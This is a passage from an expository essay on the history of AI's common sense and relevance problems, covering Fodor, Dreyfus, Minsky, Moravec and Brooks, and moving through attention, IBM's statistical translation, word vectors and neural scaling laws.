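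Fodor also objected to the rule that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe at a time when his refrigerator is on. Switching it on therefore turns every particle into a fridgeon, and a program that tracked fridgeons would find that almost everything changes all the time. Nobody would write such a program, because people already know which properties are worth tracking. Reiter's rules also depend on a programmer who has chosen which properties to track.

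### Dreyfus on context

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that looking for relevant facts was the wrong way to describe what people do. He developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work. Set out premise by premise, it goes roughly like this:

1. To understand a remark or act sensibly, you have to respond to what matters in the situation and ignore the rest.
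2. Facts don't matter in themselves. What matters depends on the context.
3. A program that has only facts and rules must use them to recognise the context. But it can't tell which facts are relevant to recognising the context without knowing a wider context, and so on without end.
4. People don't face this regress, because they are already in a situation. They have bodies, skills and concerns, and have grown up among other people's ways of doing things.
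5. These skills and concerns are not a set of beliefs, and nobody can state them completely as facts and rules.
6. So a program that has only facts and rules cannot understand as people do.

Betting on horses illustrates his point. A programmer could list what normally matters, such as a horse's age, its past races and its jockey. But the result might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod growing near the track, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. An experienced bettor can take either into account without a rule for it. A programmer could add both to the program, but an unlimited number of other cases would remain.

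The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which Dreyfus supported with examples rather than a proof. Someone could always reply that nobody had tried hard enough to write the skills down. This reply became less convincing after Cyc, whose staff tried for forty years. The third premise assumes that a program must recognise the context before it can interpret anything in it. A program might instead start with rough guesses about both the context and the things in it, and use each guess to correct the other.

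Dreyfus attributed researchers' continued optimism to what he called the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to Bar-Hillel. People assume that an early success is a first step toward the final goal, but it may not bring them anywhere near that goal. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives you no assurance of reaching the sky if you keep going. Bar-Hillel's 1960 example was a twenty-word Russian sentence with tens of thousands of possible translations. He expected that after a program reduced these to about eighty, the remaining work would take many times the effort, even though the reduction looks like most of the job.

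This is a good warning against optimistic forecasts, but it can't show that a particular step leads nowhere, because early successes are sometimes first steps. In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought statistical methods were a dead end, and *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey containing his argument, had a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics".

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

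A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so it can learn about string from how people use the word, without anyone giving it a list of facts. Writers describe people pulling toys along by a string and hardly ever pushing them with one. They don't explain why, but a model that predicts their sentences well must have learned the pattern. A model can therefore absorb facts that writers left out because every reader knew them.

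Lenat thought that statistics could not tell a program what "they" referred to in sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the answer. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that language models had scored above 90 per cent by 2019 on a test of such sentence pairs. The researchers did not conclude that the models had common sense, since a model may use clues in the wording that people don't. But Lenat was wrong that no statistical method could make these choices.

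Weaver was closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel had allowed, but Bar-Hillel was right that the neighbouring words are not enough by themselves. A language model also uses what it has learned from billions of other sentences, which supplies some of the knowledge that he thought would require a universal encyclopaedia. Programs did turn out to need a great deal of knowledge. Having to write it down was a difficulty with the method, and researchers avoided it by having models learn from text.

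Language models also give reason to reconsider Yudkowsky's renaming test. A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number. If its developers reassigned all the numbers before training, the model would learn just as well, because it learns how the pieces relate to one another. If they reassigned the numbers after training, its output would be nonsense, as Hanson said of people. A program can therefore handle language well even if its names are meaningless. Cyc's weakness may have been that it had too few connections between its names, and that people had to make them all.

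Minsky considered a program that collected common sense knowledge from the Web, and objected that people have never recorded much of what they know because it seems too obvious. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this problem reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They found that a huge collection of Web text mentioned people being murdered far more often than blinking or exhaling, so a program that used word counts to judge how often things happen would be badly wrong about everyday life.

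Language models do more than count words, and they partly overcome this bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that models estimated the likelihood of common but rarely mentioned events better than earlier methods did. But the models overestimated the likelihood of very rare events, even more than text overrepresents them. The models tested were much smaller than today's.

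In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples from 2023, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, a subject that presumably no one had ever written about. Lenat and Marcus wanted to pair language models with Cyc so that each could be used to catch the other's mistakes. Their examples were single questions to a system that much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of what models can do now.

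Minsky's string question has become a poor test for a different reason. He repeated it for so many years that the answer is now in models' training text, and "pushing on a string" is a common expression for useless effort. A right answer therefore doesn't show whether a model inferred it from how people use string or learned it from Minsky.

### Relevance as something learned

Language models handle relevance within a text mainly by an operation called attention. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built a whole network around it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it first on translation. Nearly all of today's large language models descend from that design. Leaving out some details, each round of attention works like this:

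1. The network represents each word as a list of numbers.
2. From this list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value.
3. To find how much word j matters to word i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, and adds up the results. It divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of the lists, to get a score sᵢⱼ.
4. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).
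5. It adds together the values of all the words, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the result to update word i.

In an invented example, the scores for "pen" in "The box was in the pen" might be 2 for "box", 1 for "in" and 0 for "was", ignoring the other words. The weights would then be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "box" would have the most influence on how the network represents "pen". In a real model, the scores depend on numbers that the computer adjusts during training, and the network repeats the operation in many successive layers. The network also has information about word order, so it can treat "the pen in the inkstand" differently from "the inkstand in the pen".

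When Google announced the design, it gave the example "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." One part of the network gave "animal" the most weight when processing "it". When "wide" replaced "tired", the weight moved to "street". Google chose this single example, and attention weights do not fully explain what a network does, but no programmer had written a rule about tired animals or wide streets.

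Attention avoids the predicament of Dennett's robots even though the network compares every word in a text with every other word. Each comparison takes only a few multiplications, and computer chips can do enormous numbers of them at once. A text of 1,000 words needs at most a million comparisons in each round. A text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many, which takes a lot of computation but far less than checking every combination of facts. The network's general knowledge is spread through the numbers it uses to make each prediction, so it does not have to search that knowledge one fact at a time.

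Fodor's choice between consulting everything and working with a small selection is less of a dilemma than he thought, because a computation made of simple local steps can respond to the whole of a long text. Dreyfus's regress is also less of a problem, because the network doesn't have to identify the context before it interprets the words. Each layer adjusts the representation of every word based on the others, so the interpretations of the words and the context can develop together.

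Dreyfus was probably right that people can't state all their skills as rules, and language models learn skills that nobody has stated as rules. By 1992 he accepted that neural networks don't need explicit rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had needs, desires and a body like theirs. Language models seem to show that a network can do much of this without them.

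He could reply that the models learn what is relevant from people. Writers mention what matters to them and leave out the rest, so their writing records what they found relevant. This selectiveness makes text a good source for learning what to notice, even though it also makes text a poor source of obvious facts. If so, models should do worst where human writing gives little guidance about what matters.

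Programs are better at finding what is relevant than they were, but the problem is not solved. Attention covers only the text in a model's context, and models can give weight to the wrong parts of it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time got many more of them wrong. The models did better when told to ignore irrelevant information, which suggests that they could often recognise it but didn't always do so unprompted.

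A problem close to the original frame problem appears when researchers try to change what a model has already learned. If they edit its internal numbers so that it says a man has a new son, it should also say that the man's daughter has a new brother, but her birthplace should stay the same. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The methods often changed the fact itself but not the facts that followed from it. The best results came from leaving the model's numbers unchanged and putting the new fact in the text it was reading, where attention could use it.

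## Methods that did not fit the problems

After Reiter found a better way to write the rules, logic handled the colour of Jack's toy box well, but no set of rules covered everything that might affect a horse race. Minsky thought there was a pattern to which methods suited which problems, and that AI had stalled because researchers kept looking for one method that would work for every problem.

### Few causes or many

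In 1992, Minsky described how he tried to stop students from asking whether logic or neural networks were the better way to represent knowledge. He wanted them to ask how many factors a problem involves and how much influence each factor has. Minsky later worked on the idea with Push Singh, his doctoral student, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In 2004 they published a chart of the answers, which they called the causal diversity matrix. Somewhat simplified, it looks like this:

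| | Few causes | A moderate number | Many causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects | Easy | | Statistics and neural networks |
| Moderate effects | | Analogy and past cases | |
| Large effects | Logic and other symbolic reasoning | | Intractable, so find a better representation |

Recognising textures, such as telling whether part of a picture shows skin or cloud, belongs at the top right. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels independently points to the right answer 51 per cent of the time. One pixel is almost useless, but a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time, and changing a single pixel rarely changes the result. Neural networks suit such problems because their units add up many small pieces of evidence.

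Program verification, which means proving that a program does what it should, belongs at the bottom left. If a password check tests for "not equal" instead of "equal", the program accepts every password except the correct one. A single wrong instruction can break a program even if thousands of others are correct, so a checker has to follow the logic step by step.

Minsky and his colleagues suggested that human social reasoning might belong in the middle, and a children's story would belong there too. Such problems may be too messy for a small set of rules but offer too few examples to train a statistical model. A program could explain Janet's remark about the paints by comparing it with remembered cases in which someone belittled something in order to get it.

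The story doesn't fit the middle of the chart perfectly, because a different opening sentence can change what Janet's remark means. A longer story with many such details would move toward the intractable corner. In 1992, Minsky recommended learning and analogy for problems in that corner, and semantic networks, which join concepts by labelled links, for problems in the middle. By 2004, analogy had moved to the middle. He and his colleagues called the chart a first draft and accepted that readers might disagree even about its axes.

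A more basic difficulty is that the number of causes in a problem depends on how someone describes it. A photograph of a cat contains a huge number of interacting pixels but only a few ears, paws and whiskers. Anyone who advises finding a better representation accepts that a new description can make an intractable problem manageable. A method that found its own descriptions might therefore work in regions of the chart assigned to other methods.

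### The argument against a single method

Minsky's explanation of the stall runs roughly as follows:

1. Problems differ in how many causes they have and how large the effects are.
2. Each method suits some of these structures and not others.
3. Everyday life includes problems of every kind, often mixed together.
4. So no single method can produce general ability.
5. Researchers nevertheless looked for the one best method.
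6. So they built good specialised programs, and general ability did not appear.

For the second premise, Minsky had a proof in at least one case. Imagine a light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and turns the light on if the total exceeds a threshold t. The light must be off when neither switch is up, so t can't be negative. Each switch must turn it on alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then

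w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t,

and the light stays on when both are up. No choice of weights works. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969).

But a network with an extra layer can control the light. One unit detects that at least one switch is up, another detects that both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. So the proof shows that a particular network didn't suit the problem, and the remedy was a different network rather than logic.

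David Wolpert proved a much broader result in 1996. Averaged over every possible way that unseen cases could turn out, all learning methods predict them equally well. For every world in which a method's guess is right, there is another in which it is wrong. This does not prove Minsky's fourth step, because the average includes worlds with no regularities. In the actual world, nearby pixels tend to have similar colours and sentences follow grammar, so one method could still do well on most of the problems people care about.

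Good evidence supports the fifth premise. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes Allen Newell's 1962 view that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". Minsky and Papert came to doubt this when they built a robot with a camera and a hand. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and it could rarely work out a block's shape from the picture without information about what sort of objects to expect.

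Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, blamed researchers for trying to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible. Supporters of symbolic programs cared too much about logical consistency, and supporters of neural networks wanted as little built-in structure as possible. Programmers' habits made this worse. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky recalled that combining methods seemed "almost immoral" to people who had learned to pick one good method and remove every bug.

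Cyc is a difficult case for this explanation, because it had many special-purpose reasoners and still did not become generally intelligent. Minsky could reasonably reply that they all drew on facts people had written by hand, so Cyc lacked variety in how it learned. But that would still mean that having many methods is not enough.

### A manager that switches methods

Minsky's remedy was to put many methods in one system, with managers that choose among them. It would work like this:

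1. The system recognises what type of problem it faces.
2. It chooses a "way to think", meaning a combination of knowledge, goals and reasoning methods that has suited such problems.
3. Other parts, called critics, watch for signs that this is failing.
4. When a critic detects trouble, the system adapts the method or switches to another.

The system would run several ways of thinking at once, so it would not have to start again each time it switched between them. For example, a child playing with blocks wants one that is out of reach. She first thinks about distances and her own arm, then about whether another child could pass it to her. When he takes the block for himself, she offers to trade one she doesn't need. Within a minute, the problem has changed from spatial to social to economic.

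Minsky also wanted managers to avoid averaging. Singh explains that if two methods disagree, the manager should treat the conflict as a sign that it needs a third point of view. Knowing what usually goes wrong would be as important as knowing what works, and Minsky suspected that much of what people know is of this negative kind.

A manager would still need to recognise the type of problem, and Charniak and DeJong had much the same difficulty in choosing a frame or script. Minsky proposed giving the manager a great deal of knowledge about when each method works. That knowledge could be more useful than more facts about supermarkets, but somebody would have to supply it or find a way for the system to learn it.

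In 2002, Minsky discussed the plan with about twenty researchers, including Lenat and Schank. They agreed that no single technique could handle a wide enough range of problems. But two pointed out that nobody had said what the parts would be, and others disagreed about whether Cyc was 90 per cent of the solution or 10 per cent. Sloman proposed testing progress with short scenarios. In one, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a shelf, and someone asks why. "To get the box" is a good answer, while "to get to the top of the ladder" is true but misses the point.

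Singh built a small prototype for his 2005 doctoral thesis, in which simulated characters worked together on simple structures. Nobody has built a full version, so the main evidence for Minsky's remedy of combining methods is that other methods failed. As with the robot's edges and surfaces, those failures can't show that the remedy would have been enough.

### Reasoning before seeing

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that researchers were wrong to try to program adult reasoning before the perception and movement it depends on. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform as well as adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

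As evidence, Moravec (1984) recalled in *Robots That Rove* that early robots with cameras and arms used more powerful computers than the programs that had solved calculus problems. With luck, they could sometimes find a block and grab it. His own Stanford Cart could cross a cluttered room using a television camera, but it stopped to compute for about 15 minutes before each metre, so the trip took five hours.

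In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) attributed the paradox to evolution. Evolution has been improving the eyes and muscles of vertebrates for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have done paperwork for only about ten thousand. Written arithmetic uses only a tiny part of the brain's activity, and the rest is mostly a distraction. A machine made of a few cogwheels can therefore add better than a person, even though it can't see.

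He also estimated how much computation seeing takes. The eye has about a million effective pixels, and its nerve cells check each one for an edge about ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 calculations for each check, so detecting edges takes at least a billion calculations a second, before recognising any objects. He scaled this up to about 100 trillion calculations a second for the whole brain, which would have taken a million personal computers of the time.

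This part of the argument describes something close to a hard obstacle, since any method would have to process the picture, but only until computers became fast enough. The mismatch was in the order of work. Moravec expected success to come mainly from robots that first navigated like simple animals, then learned from experience, then planned ahead, and finally reasoned as people do. He thought reasoning programs would continue to fail to achieve full common sense in words.

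Hans Moravec was right about reasoning programs with hand-written rules when he warned in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it knew nothing about people, diseases or bicycles. But language models learned to talk sensibly about all three before robots could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house. Moravec's paradox therefore held up well as an observation about which tasks are easy for machines, but it was much less reliable as advice about where to start, at least for conversation.

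### Robots and the world

Moravec thought that working on robots was the most promising route to a reasoning machine. Brooks's objection went further, because he thought that intelligence without a body and an environment was the wrong target.

In *Intelligence without Reason* (1991), Rodney Brooks described a movement to study intelligence from the bottom up, using robots that carry out tasks in the world on their own. He set out much of the argument in a companion paper, *Intelligence without Representation*. Most of evolutionary time went into developing movement and sensing, he argued, which suggests that these are the hard part of intelligence. A program that works on a simplified description of the world, such as a list of blocks and their positions, avoids that part, because the researchers who wrote the description have already done most of the intelligent work by deciding what matters.

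Brooks built his robots in layers. The lowest might steer away from obstacles, the next might wander, and a third might head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and higher layers could override lower ones. The robot had no central model of the room, because it could look at the room again whenever it needed to. Brooks objected to the assumption that a machine needs an objective model in which it identifies and tracks every object. Critics often read him as rejecting all internal representation, but the quotations in a 2020 historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, make his narrower objection clearer.

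The approach worked for some things. Brooks says its practical effects are worth billions of dollars a year, partly through the "behaviour trees" that game developers use to control characters. He also suggested robot vacuum cleaners in the 1980s, when reviewers were hostile to the idea behind them. But neither Brooks nor anyone else got from a robot that avoids furniture to one that understands Janet by adding layers.

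Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that a program could have a real environment without having a body. It could work in an operating system or a database, where experiments are cheap and need little special equipment. His suggestion has held up well, since language models now write and run code, read the error messages and try again in an environment that responds to what they do.

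Minsky agreed with Moravec and Brooks that a small child's abilities were the real challenge, but he thought building robots was a slow way to study them. Wired News reported his complaint that graduate students were wasting three years "soldering and repairing robots, instead of making them smart". In his Web of Stories interview, he said a laboratory's newest robot might work for three hours a day, and one student might need six weeks for an experiment that would take five minutes in simulation. If researchers used simulated stick figures, one computer could serve twenty students at once.

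Later work on robots partly supports him. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would have worn out any physical hand. But the simulation wasn't accurate enough. The researchers had to keep varying its friction, sizes and other properties so that the real hand would be like one more variation, and even then the hand finished only a fifth of the hardest scrambles. Brooks could fairly say that the details missing from the simulation were the hard part.

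Brooks has since made a similar complaint about humanoid robots. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports a colleague's remark that Brooks is partly to blame for the current enthusiasm for them. In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that such robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. This claim is narrower than his objection to AI without bodies, and it fits the evidence better. It concerns skills for which touch matters and for which there is no large record to learn from.

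### One method for text, code and pictures

Minsky's claim about methods is easier to test, because he specified what single methods would fail to do. In 1990, he wrote that neural networks with little structure could not handle parsing, recursion or searching a tree of possibilities, essentially because they lacked adequate short-term memory. In *Smart Machines*, he wrote that researchers would probably have to design different kinds of network for stories, geometry, chains of reasoning and vision.

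The first exception was sentence parsing. Rules had been the normal method and, according to the chart, they would seem to suit the problem, since one word can change the structure of a whole sentence. But by 2004, Minsky and his colleagues accepted that statistical methods had succeeded at parsing. Charniak, who had moved from work on children's stories to statistics, contributed to that success with a parser he published in 2000. It learned from sentences analysed by hand and scored about 90 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy.

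The exceptions then became much larger. In 2020, researchers at Google cut pictures into small squares and fed them to nearly the same kind of network that others were using for text. A 224-by-224-pixel picture becomes 196 squares, which the network treats much like the words of a sentence. With enough training pictures, the network recognised objects as well as the best networks designed for vision.

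In 2022, DeepMind went further with Gato, a single network that played video games, described pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. The developers converted everything into sequences of numbers and trained the network to predict what came next. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. It excelled at few tasks and conversed poorly, but it used the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) for all of them. Larger models now handle text, code and pictures far better. Code matters most here, because a single wrong character can ruin a program, and such problems would fall under logic in the chart.

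This counts heavily against the claim that researchers must design a different method for each kind of problem. Deep networks probably got past the chart's limits by doing what it recommends for intractable problems, which is to find a new description of the problem. When a network classifies a photograph, its last layer usually just adds up weighted evidence, as the perceptron did. The earlier layers turn the pixels into features that make such a sum work. In effect, the network moves the problem into the region of the chart that suits statistics, without anyone having to supply the new description.

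Another reason Minsky distrusted statistics was that he thought numbers were too opaque for a machine to reason with. The number 12, for example, doesn't show whether it came from 5 plus 7 or 9 plus 3. He concluded that a network might recognise an apple but could not think about apples. A language model, however, represents a word by thousands of numbers and changes them as it processes the surrounding text. Those numbers can encode much more than the strength of a link, and the models answer questions about where to find an apple and what to do with one.

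He was closer to right about memory. The networks of 1990 lacked a kind of memory that language needs. Singh made a similar criticism of the statistical models of 2003, which could not hold a temporary interpretation while processing something else. Researchers supplied this memory by adding attention, which gives a network access to everything earlier in its text, including its own notes. This changed the network's design, but researchers still trained one network on everything.

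### Many mechanisms inside and around a network

Someone who accepts Minsky's view of the mind could reply that a trained network contains many methods, even if a single procedure produced them. Some evidence supports this. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, which is a crude kind of reasoning from past cases. In 2025, the company's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95.

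These pathways are a good example of different methods compensating for each other, but no manager chose among them. The network added their contributions together, which is closer to the averaging that Minsky disliked. Some models have a part that chooses among subnetworks called experts. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which subjects. The choices seemed to depend more on grammar, so this part is not much like a manager that recognises a social problem and picks a social method.

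Models that write out their reasoning have developed something closer to the "critics" Minsky described. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it mainly for getting them right. During training, the model increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches when it seemed to be stuck. Nobody had written a list of ways to think or rules for switching between them.

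Minsky may have been right that general ability needs many mechanisms and some way of changing course. He was wrong, or at least premature, to think that researchers would have to design and organise them. He may also deserve less credit for the first claim than it seems, because almost any large network will contain several mechanisms if someone looks hard enough, and a claim that fits every network can't explain why the earlier ones failed.

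Systems that combine a network with separate programs are better evidence for him, because people built them that way on purpose. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) paired a language model with a symbolic program that proves facts about diagrams. Many proofs need a point or line that isn't in the original diagram. When the symbolic program ran out of deductions, the language model suggested one to add, and the program tried again. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic program solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model's help. Using a network for the guesses and logic for the proof is almost exactly the approach recommended in the chart.

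But a year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, including the geometry problem, by writing proofs in ordinary language. It explored several lines of reasoning at once and did not need a symbolic geometry program. The combination had been the best method available until a more general system caught up. Richard Sutton had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computing power usually overtake those that rely on human design.

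Developers still combine language models with search engines, calculators and programs that test code, because these are cheaper or more reliable for particular jobs. This additional software can make a large difference. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation found that the same model scored much higher with a different set-up. So the products people use are more varied than the training method behind them.

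The success of neural networks is also a problem for any explanation based only on unsuitable methods, because researchers already had such networks in the 1950s. In 1990, Minsky gave two reasons why they had fallen behind: symbolic programs improved so quickly in the 1960s that they outclassed the networks, and the networks needed far more computation and memory than machines of that period had.

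## Learning from text, and the shortage of computing power

The second reason applied to every method that learns from examples. The simplest such method for language is to count how often words follow one another. Researchers tried it around 1950 but soon dropped it. In the 1970s and 1980s a few of them returned to it with faster machines and more text, and their work began the change that ended the standstill in language.

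### Counting words

In 1948 Claude Shannon, later one of the Dartmouth proposers, described English as a chain in which the last few words determine the probability of the next. A trigram model looks at the last two:

P(third word | first two) = count(all three in order) / count(first two in order)

If a collection of text contains "the red" 200 times and "the red paint" 6 times, the model gives "paint" a probability of 0.03 after "the red".

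Learning from text is hard because most possible word sequences never appear in any text. Norvig (2011), in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three words. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky based an objection to statistical models on this problem. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and the same words in reverse order are not even grammatical. Since neither had ever occurred, he argued, any statistical model would have to treat them alike. According to Lee, researchers turned to knowledge written down by experts because of this argument, some discouraging results about machine learning and the weakness of computers.

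The remedy for missing sequences is called smoothing. In its crudest form, the program adds one to every count:

P(second word | first) = (count(both in order) + 1) / (count(first) + V),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. If "green" occurs 1,000 times, never before "ideas", and V is 9,000, then "ideas" gets a probability of 1/10,000 instead of zero. Norvig tried a model of this kind on books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky's sentence could have got into them. It made the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Fernando Pereira had earlier got a factor of 200,000 with a better model.

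Counts of short word sequences capture a surprising amount of word order. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM cut 38 short sentences into words and had a trigram model put them back in order. A ten-word sentence has 3.6 million possible orders. The model restored 24 sentences exactly and found another order with the same meaning for 8 more. But it also turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions research organization has two." The result is nonsense made of plausible short stretches, because the model predicts each word from only the previous two.

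### IBM's translations

IBM wanted to use computers for translation. Wilks (1993) saw its approach as essentially a continuation of Warren Weaver's 1949 idea that a foreign language is a code to be cracked. Researchers had abandoned that idea for theoretical reasons, but Brown and colleagues thought the true obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. The Canadian parliament, which must publish its debates in English and French, had supplied about 100 million words of English with the matching French.

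To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e).

This is the formula from speech recognition, with French in place of sound. The first factor comes from counts of English word pairs. The second depends on how many French words each English word produces, which words they are and where they go. For example, when "John does beat the dog" becomes "Le chien est battu par Jean", "beat" produces two French words and "does" produces none.

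The program had pairs of sentences, but nobody had marked which words matched. It worked this out by repeated guessing. Suppose, in a simplified version, that it has only two pairs, "the dog" with "le chien" and "the cat" with "le chat":

1. It starts by treating all three French words as equally likely translations of each English word, so "the" produces "le" with probability 1/3.
2. It divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the matching phrase, in proportion to the current probabilities. "The" gets half the credit for "le" twice, but half the credit for "chien" and for "chat" only once each.
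3. It recalculates the probabilities from these credits, and "the" now produces "le" with probability 1/2.
4. It repeats the last two steps. The probability rises to 3/5, then to about 0.69, and goes on climbing toward 1, which leaves "chien" to "dog" and "chat" to "cat".

From 40,000 real pairs, the program learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la", and that "not" usually becomes two French words. It also learned that "hear" becomes "bravo" with probability 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

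To test actual translation, the team cut the English vocabulary to 1,000 words and gave the program 73 new sentences. Only 5 per cent of the program's translations exactly matched the official ones, though the team judged 48 per cent reasonable. One of the failures was "You need of the whole benefits available." Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch. The results were modest, but the program had no dictionary or grammar, and the team had used about one per cent of its data for the translation part.

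This is close to a controlled test of whether computing power and data had been missing, because the basic idea was forty years old. The test is imperfect because statisticians had worked out the procedure of repeated guessing in the meantime, mostly in the 1970s, which also gave IBM a better way to use the data. Google based its public translation service on descendants of IBM's approach for about ten years, until it began to switch to neural networks in 2016.

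### Words as lists of numbers

IBM's program treated each word as a separate symbol, so what it learned about "tall" didn't help it with "taller". The linguist J. R. Firth had suggested a way around this in 1957, in a line that Lee quotes: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

A program can follow his advice by representing each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In an invented example, count how often three words occur near "picture" and near "eat":

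| | near "picture" | near "eat" |
|---|---|---|
| paints | 40 | 1 |
| crayons | 30 | 1 |
| soup | 1 | 50 |

Each row is a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. The cosine is almost exactly 1 for "paints" and "crayons" and about 0.04 for "paints" and "soup". A program that has read only about children drawing with crayons can use this similarity to make a sensible guess about paints.

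In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network that learned the vectors as it learned to predict the next word. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also made the network assign a higher probability to one about a dog running in a room. It predicted better than the best counting models, but training it on about 14 million words of news took 40 processors three weeks. Ten years later, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google simplified the network so much that it could learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

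A single vector for "pen" can't distinguish the writing tool from the enclosure, so the next networks adjusted each vector to suit the surrounding text. Attention proved the best way to do this. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which used it, had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion pieces of text, each a word or part of a word. Its training repeated a simple cycle:

1. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives every possible next piece a probability.
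2. The computer looks at the piece that really came next. If the network gave it probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as p shrinks.
3. The computer works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

### Why the next word can depend on a motive

Nothing in this cycle mentions stories or people. But some words are hard to predict without knowing what a character wants. Take Charniak's story about the paints and give it an ending:

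*Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and says, "Those paints make your picture look funny." Jack believes her, throws the paints in the fire and fetches his crayons. Janet is …*

"Upset" is a good guess, because Janet has just lost what she wanted. If only the opening is changed, so that Janet wants Jack to win a painting competition, the last sentence should probably end with "pleased", because he has taken her advice.

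A trigram model predicts from the previous two words, which are "Janet is" in both versions, so it makes the same prediction for both. To take the opening into account, it would need counts for sequences of 36 words, and even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁴⁴ such sequences. Suppose that a network that ignores Janet's motive gives "upset" and "pleased" a probability of 0.3 each, while one that uses the motive gives the right word 0.5. Their losses on that word are 1.20 and 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours weights that let the network use the motive.

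A network that predicts this ending may not be reasoning about Janet. It may have learned only that people who want a thing are usually upset when someone burns it, which is enough to predict the ending but wouldn't explain her remark. One word in a long passage also contributes very little to the average loss, so a network can predict well overall while failing to capture motives like hers.

### Scaling laws

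Researchers found that the average loss falls quite predictably. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many networks of different sizes. As long as nothing else held a network back, its loss L fell as a power of the number of weights N, the amount of text D and the computation C:

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

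The researchers fitted the constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ to their results. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each further cut of 11 per cent takes ten times as much computation as the last.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined size and data in a single formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

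The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the network and however much text it was trained on, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, which gives a loss of about 1.99 under the formula. For roughly the same computation, the formula gives 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion pieces. The team trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most of the tasks they tried. Other researchers refitted the data in 2024 and got rather different constants, but the general form of the formula held up.

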